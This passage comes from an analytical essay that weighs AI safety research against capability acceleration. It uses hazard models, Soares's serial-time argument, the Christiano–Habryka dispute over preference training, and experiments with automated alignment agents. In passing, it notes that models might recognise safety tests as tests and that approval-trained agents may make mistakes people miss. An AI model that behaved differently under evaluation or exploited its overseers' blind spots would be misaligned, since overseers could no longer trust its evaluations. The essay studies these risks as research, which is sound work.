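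The 0.008 is the difference between two effects. Faster capability research leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, which adds 0.010, but it also shortens the laboratory's exposure to standing hazard, which subtracts 0.002.

Whether more capability research raises or lowers the risk depends on how productive safety research is. If safety research were a tenth as productive as in the fitted scenario and models were just as dangerous, the two effects would be 0.0056 and 0.0090, and more capability research would lower the risk. The sign changes at about 16% of the fitted productivity. Below that level, a project's contribution to capability lowers the risk, so no positive exchange rate applies. Gan finds that if safety research produces nothing, limits on capability compute raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because they only prolong the exposure.

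These figures count the hazard to everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same model to three competing laboratories, each of which bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. At full speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A laboratory's impatience and the part of the hazard it doesn't bear would together justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075, and in the model the rest is due to the race for a commercial prize. This result depends on fitting the model to an assumed racing speed, so it isn't evidence about real companies, but it shows how much a laboratory's private exchange rate could differ from one that counts the risk to the public.

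### Absolute and relative risk reduction

A month of safety research removes a proportion of the later hazard, so its effect in percentage points depends on how large that hazard was. The table ignores the small hazard of waiting and shows the effect of a year of research if it multiplies the cumulative hazard by 0.356.

| Risk before | Cumulative hazard before | Risk after | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the original risk |
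|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.303 | 56% | 34 | 38% |
| 75% | 1.386 | 39% | 36 | 48% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 9.7% | 15 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 3.7% | 6.3 | 63% |
| 5% | 0.051 | 1.8% | 3.2 | 64% |

The same knowledge reduces estimated risk by 36 percentage points for someone who starts at 75% and by about 6 points for someone who starts at 10%. The reduction is slightly smaller at 90% than at 75%, because much of the remaining hazard would come after a catastrophe had already happened. A small proportional cut in hazard lowers risk by the most percentage points when the starting risk is 63%, where H equals 1.

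If two projects each reduce the whole hazard by a fixed proportion, the one with the larger proportional reduction is better at every starting risk. When projects work in different ways, their ranking can depend on the starting risk. For example, project A might multiply the cumulative hazard by 0.356, while project B closes off one route to catastrophe and so subtracts a fixed 0.08.

| Starting risk | After project A | After project B | Better project |
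|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 39% | 73% | A |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.5% | B |

Two funders could agree on everything each project does and still choose different projects if one thinks the risk is 75% and the other thinks it is 10%.

Published estimates of the risk range from at least as low as 5% to at least as high as 75%. Gan compares the AI Futures Project's 75% with the 25% that the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and with surveys of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% to 10%. In cumulative hazard, 75% is 27 times as much as 5%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 75% is conditional on a full-speed race to systems that outperform human experts, while Samotsvety's figure includes worlds without such a race. Gan notes that the conditional probability should be higher, so substituting one figure for another without adjustment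 would be a mistake.

Conclusions about proportions are less sensitive to the starting risk. When Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks from 5% to 90%, the fitted productivity stayed at 0.086. One rule for moving customers' compute to safety lowered the risk from 75% to 51%, from 25% to 14% and from 5% to 2.6%, cutting the cumulative hazard by just under half each time. Gan assumed in every rerun that a year's pause would cut the hazard by the same proportion whatever the starting risk, so the reruns can't test whether safety research works in proportion.

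If safety research is less productive than the fit implies, the estimated effect of Gan's monthly cap on hazard depends on what is held fixed. Suppose the research is half as productive. If models are as dangerous as the fit implies, the full-speed risk rises from 75% to 93.5%, and the cap lowers it to 88.1%. If the full-speed risk is instead held at 75%, models must be less dangerous than the fit implies, and the cap raises the risk to 81.6%. The cap can raise the risk because a capped laboratory has to develop more slowly when research is weaker, and a lower monthly hazard over many more months can add up to a higher total risk.

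### How far to trust the numbers

Almost all the inputs are judgments, and Gan says nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks better models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research in recent years. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism but thinks it gives a regulator no number to rely on.

The 8.3% comes from one group's view of a whole regulatory regime, which Gan converts into a year's pause. The fitted productivity would be 0.117 if the pause had left a 30% risk instead of 40%, and 0.060 if it had left 50%. A ten-point change in one judgment therefore changes the value of a month's research by about a third, and the fixed-date break-even ranges from 0.9% to 1.5% of the capability range.

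The 2.82 at the top of the range is also a derived figure. Gan calculates this unprotected hazard by taking the hazard the laboratory faces at full speed, with the protection it has built up by then, and dividing out that protection. The more productive safety research is, the more protection there is to divide out, and the higher the unprotected hazard. If safety research were completely unproductive, the figure would be 0.598. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the unprotected standing hazard at the top would be 9.08 a month, and a month of research would offset 0.9% of the range.

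The form e^(−S) also assumes that safety knowledge reduces the hazard from every route to catastrophe in the same proportion, but most safety results deal with one route. Testers found serious vulnerabilities about 73% less often in Anthropic's newer misuse classifiers than in the previous generation. Taken at face value, that is a reduction of 1.3 log-hazard units, as much as 15 months of research produces in the fitted model. But if the route that the classifiers guard accounted for a tenth of all hazard, total hazard would fall by about 7%, or 0.076 units. Even a perfect classifier would reduce it by only −ln 0.9, or 0.105 units. Log-hazard units can be added across projects that protect the same routes, but adding them across projects that protect different routes overstates the total reduction.

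Measurement could start with failures that are frequent enough to count, since researchers can estimate how much a safeguard lowers their rate. Loss of control has no comparable record of failures, so evaluators would have to infer its risk from tests that a capable model might recognise as tests.

Gan's papers on risk ceilings, compute allocation, competing laboratories and agreements between countries share an author, a model and a set of targets, so matching results among them add little evidence. Two of them report a productivity of 0.086, but both figures come from the same fit. An independent check would need a different model, or estimates from a group other than the AI Futures Project of how much a year of safety research would help.

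The algebraic results are better supported than the numerical estimates. Under a power law, ε/β is the threshold for growth, and productivity cancels out of the fixed-level comparison when waiting is safe and research is equally useful at every date. A researcher who doubts the 8.3% figure can still use these results to identify which belief a net-positive claim depends on.

### Risk reduced per researcher

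Programmes that train or fund safety researchers often need a unit they can count before results are known. One candidate is the quality-weighted researcher-year. A year of work by an average safety researcher might count as 1, a year by someone three times as productive as 3, and a year spent half on unrelated work as 0.5. The weights are judgments about productivity and relevance, and even if they are well chosen, the unit still measures effort.

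Suppose that the equivalent of 1,000 average researchers produced all the safety learning in Gan's scenario, which amounts to 1.03 log-hazard units a year. Each researcher-year would then contribute 0.00103 units. If the knowledge from one researcher-year were in place at the start of the period, it would lower the cumulative hazard of 1.386 by 0.0014 and the probability of catastrophe by about 0.036 percentage points. With a starting risk of 10%, the same knowledge would lower the probability by about 0.010 points.

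Both figures are averages, but a funder wants to know what one more researcher adds. If extra researchers had the same diminishing returns as extra compute has in the learning multiplier, 1% more of them would add 0.25% to learning. One more researcher-year would then contribute a quarter of the average, or 0.009 points at the 75% baseline. If the person would have done safety research without the programme, the programme's contribution is close to zero.

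Risk reduced per researcher also leaves out the researcher's effect on capabilities unless it is added. If a researcher's work shortens the time to dangerous systems, the estimate should also count the risk that the lost months would have removed. In a field of a thousand researchers, an average researcher-year supplies 12/1,000 of a month of the field's learning, or about nine hours. The year's work is net-positive only if it brings later capabilities forward by less than that, according to the fixed-level break-even near the start of the period where waiting is almost safe.

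## How the choice of unit reverses the verdict on a project

The nine-hour figure treats all hours of safety research as interchangeable. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that they aren't. He thinks most projects defended as "more alignment than capability" do more harm than good, because they add to a plentiful kind of research while using up a scarce one.

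### Serial time

In Soares's invented example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each need 25 years of serial time. Adding people doesn't speed these up, because each step depends on the one before.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project would complete all 900 person-years of parallel safety work but bring AGI two years closer. The remaining-work test for whether to go ahead compares the shares of safety and capability work that the project would complete. Here the years until AGI stand in for the capability work.

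| Unit for safety work | Needed before | Needed after | Share completed | Share of the time to AGI used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 7.7% |
| Serial years | 25 | 25 | 0% | 7.7% |

The project passes by a wide margin when measured in person-years but fails in serial years, because 24 years remain and the four problems need 25.

The argument has four premises:

1. Part of alignment research is serial.
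2. The serial part decides whether alignment is finished in time.
3. Research that advances capability brings dangerous AI closer in calendar time.
4. The alignment results that come with capability advances are mostly parallel work.

Soares bases the first premise on the history of science. He doubts that general relativity, or Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, could have happened without one person thinking hard about it for years. He also thinks that technical fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation knows the subject well enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people join. He expects work on a theory of minds or optimisation to be the most serial, and observing how current systems behave to be the most parallel.

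The second premise holds in the example because parallel labour is easy to find. In 25 years, 36 researchers could do the 900 person-years of work. Even if only a tenth of the people did the job correctly, and only half the time, as Soares allows in another version, 720 people would be enough. The field would probably have done the work without the project, so the project's ΔS, the difference it makes to safety, is close to zero.

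Losing two years prevents the serial problems from being finished only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in 25 to 27 years. With 40 years left, they would be finished despite the project, and with 20 they would not be finished even without it. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 50 years from now would put the chance of finishing the serial problems at 25/40, or 62.5%, without the project and 23/40, or 57.5%, with it. Because the project also guarantees that the parallel work gets done, it breaks even if the probability that the field would have completed that work on its own is 57.5/62.5, or 92%. Below that, the project raises the chance of success. If the possible dates run only from 24 to 30 years, the break-even probability falls to 60%. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on a high probability that others would do the parallel work, as well as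 on a serial bottleneck.

Soares is much more positive about theoretical work on the nature of agents, even though it might advance capability, because its alignment results would be more serial. He adds that if unusual research shortens the time to AGI at all, it is more likely to shorten it by a lot, whereas somebody else would often have had a mainstream idea a few months later.

### Yudkowsky's argument and the replies

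The idea is older than Soares's example. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that work on friendly AI is more mathematical and depends more on insight, while people can build unfriendly AI by putting many pieces together. Unfriendly AI would therefore gain more from extra workers, and probably from extra computing power. He concluded that slower economic growth was good news, since he would rather have unfriendly AI arrive in 2055 than in 2035. He asked whether a conscientious person should avoid chances to increase growth, but he did not propose a campaign against it.

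In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, Christiano replied that the argument needs five claims to be true together:

- The value of the future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly.
- Such AI will come quite soon, and relevant work has begun.
- The outcome depends on having a theory of how an AI keeps its goals stable.
- Such a theory is hard mainly because of its serial depth.
- A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel AI work is.

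Christiano thought nobody could defend a probability above one half for any of the five claims, and he put the probability that all five were true below 1%. (If they were independent and each had a probability of one half, it would be about 3%.) Taking that low probability into account, he estimated that 1% more productivity would make the future 0.00002% worse, and he expected the benefits of growth, such as a lower risk of war, to far outweigh this harm.

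Yudkowsky answered that splitting almost any claim into enough steps makes it look improbable. He gave the first claim odds of 5:1 to 10:1, dismissed the second as irrelevant, treated the third and fourth as one claim with odds of 2:1 to 4:1, and gave the last odds of 10:1 or better. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives roughly 50% to 66%, at least fifty times Christiano's estimate.

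Christiano's objection is weaker against Soares's argument. An argument about a project that advances AI directly doesn't depend on the claim about the wider economy, and few people now deny that relevant AI work is under way. The claims about theory and serial depth are still in dispute.

*economic growth and parallelization of work* makes a more basic objection, that growth should favour work that parallelises badly. When people become more productive, each researcher gets more done in a working life, so one person can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done separately. On this view, the length of a serial problem depends on how fast the researchers work, and the 25-year figure holds only at today's speed.

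Commenters on Soares's argument raised two further objections. One asked whether capability research has serial parts too. If it does, a project that completes only parallel capability work won't bring AGI much closer, and the third premise fails for that project. The commenter guessed that Soares sees little serial work left on the capability side. If so, the argument depends on a difference between the two fields that the example assumes.

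The other objection is that alignment may not need a complete theory. Practical methods that work on current models and the next generation might be enough, if people can use the aligned models to develop methods for their successors. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity", which would require practical methods to stay ahead of capability at every step. Soares's 25-year problems might then still be unsolved when AGI arrives, but nobody would need the solutions.

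### Automated alignment research

Experiments with AI researchers bear on both objections. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including flattery, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, after which a separate program scored the result. For each benchmark, the score was

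(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before),

so a model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which gave no credit to a method that left any one benchmark unimproved.

The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

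The experiment doesn't measure a project ratio because the evaluators didn't test for capability externalities. They tested for a safety tax by disqualifying methods that clearly lowered general capability, but a method that raised it would have passed.

Cheap agents make parallel labour less scarce, which strengthens Soares's second premise. If agents can do much of the 900 person-years of work for a few dollars an hour, there is less reason to give up two calendar years for it.

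The results also suggest that some sequential work takes hours instead of years. The agents built on one another's results, and when Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in one run on flattery, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. However, nearly all the methods for a given failure came from the same established family. On flattery, 98% of them trained the model on its own corrected answers. The agents were searching quickly among known ideas, but Soares's serial problems need new ideas.

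How much would faster agents shorten a serial problem? If they do a share a of the work ten times as fast and the rest at the old speed, a 25-year problem takes

25 × (1 − a + a/10) years.

If alignment needs 25 years of serial work and AGI is 26 years away, then without agents the work finishes with a year to spare. If agents can do 60% of that work ten times as fast, it takes 11.5 years, and even infinitely fast agents couldn't get it below 10. But if agents can also do 90% of capability research ten times as fast, AGI arrives in 4.9 years instead of 26, and alignment succeeds only if agents can speed up at least 89% of the serial safety work. Automation can therefore make serial time scarcer even while speeding up safety research, if it speeds up capability research more.

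Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that capability researchers can usually measure what they want directly, so they can train a model, test it and adjust. Alignment researchers can't safely deploy a powerful model to see whether it does harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss.

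More research can also add less than it seems to. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong about a model's safety. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong about once in ten million cases. If they share one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Work by copies of one model probably shares more assumptions than work by different people. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists widely accepted a light-carrying aether in the nineteenth century, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists had time to find their mistake, but wrongly judging a powerful AI to be safe could lead to catastrophe before anyone noticed the error.

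Some evidence supports the practical view. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the improved model scored 65% for alignment on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the audit covered only the same ten failures, and the early version had already had some alignment-related training. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only in work that lasts days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

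Together, the 2026 results weaken the serial premise for failures that researchers already know how to test. They provide little evidence about the problems Soares had in mind, where agents get no reliable score.

### The dispute over preference training

Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the best-known real project on which people have reached opposite verdicts. They disagree because it makes models both easier to control and more useful. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

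Christiano argues that preference training is beneficial because researchers can't easily work on harder alignment problems before they have put basic solutions into practice. Proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, use the same technical parts as preference training. Working systems also let researchers observe failures instead of predicting them. But Christiano denies that progress on preference training automatically brings progress on alignment, and he asks each project to show which important failure it addresses.

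On the negative side, he guessed that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three or four years is three to four days. He argued that the technique mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, and that others would have adopted it once it mattered more.

Oliver Habryka, a critic in the discussion below the post, instead counted added investment. He thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, and that preference training accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano first found the $10 billion unreasonable, partly because adding up such claims for every event that might have mattered would explain far more variation in investment than there was. He later pointed out that this sum should use variances instead of effects.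 If yearly investment varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each account for $10 billion, because √(100 × 10²) is 100.

When Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of total AI investment of $200–500 billion, Christiano said he would probably agree. They still disagreed about how much releasing ChatGPT had shortened AI timelines. Christiano estimated one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16, because he thought that this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment and that the release might have started a race between Google and Microsoft.

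Other critics counted the safety that preference training might destroy. They argued that a model that only predicts text has no goals of its own, and that training it to please people could give it some. Christiano replied that most of the changes they described also come from ordinary training on good examples, and that he hadn't seen a clear argument that either kind of training made models more dangerous.

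| Who | Safety effect counted | Capability effect counted |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An earlier start on harder alignment problems | A few days for his own work, 1–4 weeks for ChatGPT's release |
| Habryka | None in this exchange | $10 billion of investment, 8–16 weeks for ChatGPT, more companies racing |
| Defenders of pure text prediction | Safety properties lost in training | Little or none |

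Even the capability effect depends on the unit. Several participants found OpenAI's preference-trained model only modestly better than its predecessor, which had learned from examples. But Habryka argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in public and had apparently not had preference training, was economically unviable. Others blamed the chatbot's problems on poor training data. A few points on a benchmark could separate a product that companies can sell from one they can't, so benchmark scores could understate preference training's effect on investment.

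Christiano claims that others would have developed the technique anyway. If so, the project did less to advance capabilities, but also less to advance safety. One critic concluded that the work must then have had no net effect. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. He is right, but this applies to both the safety and the capability results. An estimate is inconsistent if it gives the project full credit for its safety results but discounts its capability results because others would have found them.

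They also did not specify which weeks were lost. Christiano remarked that a week's acceleration was no great loss, since few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. He is right if the whole field moves forward together, so that safety research also starts growing a week sooner. If only capability moves forward, the lost week comes just before dangerous systems arrive, when far more people may be working on safety.

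The estimates reflect a disagreement about serial time. Christiano mainly argues that researchers had to finish preference training before they could start on harder problems. Soares would count most research on the behaviour of current models as parallel. The discussion contains one piece of evidence against Christiano's view. A contributor who had worked on preference training conceded that most follow-up work hadn't gone well on GPT-3, and that debate needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. If the next step had to wait for larger models, finishing preference training early saved less time.

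### Two invented projects

Almost every quantity in the dispute over preference training is a guess, but in an invented case we can fix the facts and change only the unit. Suppose one team develops a training method that raises a model's safety score by 20 points and its capability score by 5. Another team builds an interpretability tool that leaves the safety score unchanged and raises the capability score by 1 point, because engineers use it to fix a training fault.

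The scores don't show everything the projects do. The training method mostly fixes failures that other teams would soon have fixed, so it provides only as much protection as two months of ordinary safety research. Rival laboratories copy it, which brings every later level of capability forward by three months. The tool doesn't change any model's behaviour by itself, but other researchers use it to find hidden goals, which provides as much protection as six months of ordinary safety research. It brings capability forward by one month.

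In Gan's log-hazard units, a month of safety research is worth 0.086, and a month's earlier arrival loses the same amount.

| | Training method | Interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety points | +20 | 0 |
| Capability points | +5 | +1 |
| Project ratio in points | 4 | 0 |
| Protection gained, log-hazard units | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Protection lost by earlier arrival | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Net protection | −0.09 | +0.43 |
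| Effect on later hazard | 9% higher | 35% lower |

Measured on benchmarks, the training method looks four times as good for safety as for capability, and the tool looks like pure capability work. Measured by hazard, the tool is far better. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 75%, then ignoring the small hazard of waiting, the tool lowers it to about 59%, while the method raises it to about 78%.

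The verdict on the training method reverses because of the exchange rate between safety and capability points. Its 20 safety points add two months of protection, or 0.1 months each, while its 5 capability points take away three months, or 0.6 months each. Offsetting one capability point therefore takes six safety points, and the method produces only four. No exchange rate between points can make the verdict on the tool favorable, since the safety benchmark doesn't measure its benefit at all.

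The hazard verdict can also reverse. Suppose Soares is right and only serial progress counts. If the tool's six months of protection are all parallel work, it gains nothing and loses a month. It passes only if more than one of the six months is serial. The training method fails even if all of its protection is serial, because it gains two months and loses three.

### Reporting a break-even

A verdict on a project should therefore include the exchange rate at which it would change. For the training method, the verdict in months could be that the method lowers risk if it supplies at least three months' worth of protection, and that it supplies an estimated two, with anything from one to four plausible. A reader who disagrees can then say which number is wrong, which isn't possible if the verdict is only "more alignment than capability."

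The next step is to check whether the verdict survives the plausible range.

| | Training method | Interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Protection, plausible range | 1 to 4 months | 3 to 12 months |
| Earlier arrival, plausible range | 1 to 6 months | 0.5 to 2 months |
| Best case, net | +3 months | +11.5 months |
| Worst case, net | −5 months | +1 month |
| Verdict | Sign unknown | Net-positive |

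The central estimate for the training method is net harm, but the range includes a clear benefit, so nobody knows whether the method helps or harms overall. The tool is net-positive across its whole range unless little of its protection is serial, so its team doesn't need to settle whether it supplies four months or ten.

The extremes can exaggerate the uncertainty, because the two effects often vary together. If twice as many laboratories as expected adopt the training method, it might provide four months of protection and bring capability forward by six months, and the verdict would be the same. Only uncertainty about the ratio of the two effects can reverse the verdict.

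Uncertainty about the productivity in Gan's model therefore doesn't change which project has a positive net effect. If productivity is anywhere between 0.060 and 0.117, the training method's net effect ranges from −0.06 to −0.12, and the tool's from +0.30 to +0.59. This assumes that a month of research is worth the same to both effects, which isn't true if waiting is itself dangerous. Near the end of Gan's full-speed scenario, arriving one month sooner does less harm than losing half a month of research, so a short version of the training method, with the same proportion of two to three, would have a positive net effect.

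The same procedure helps with preference training, even though the numbers are rough. Estimates of how much it sped up capabilities run from a few days, counting only Christiano's own part, to 16 weeks, using Habryka's higher figure and giving preference training all the credit for ChatGPT. The early work passes on every estimate if it put alignment research more than 16 weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and fails on every estimate if it gained less than a few days. The participants argued at length about the speedup to capabilities but never put a number on alignment's head start, which would settle their dispute. Follow-up work had to wait for larger models, which suggests that the head start was short.
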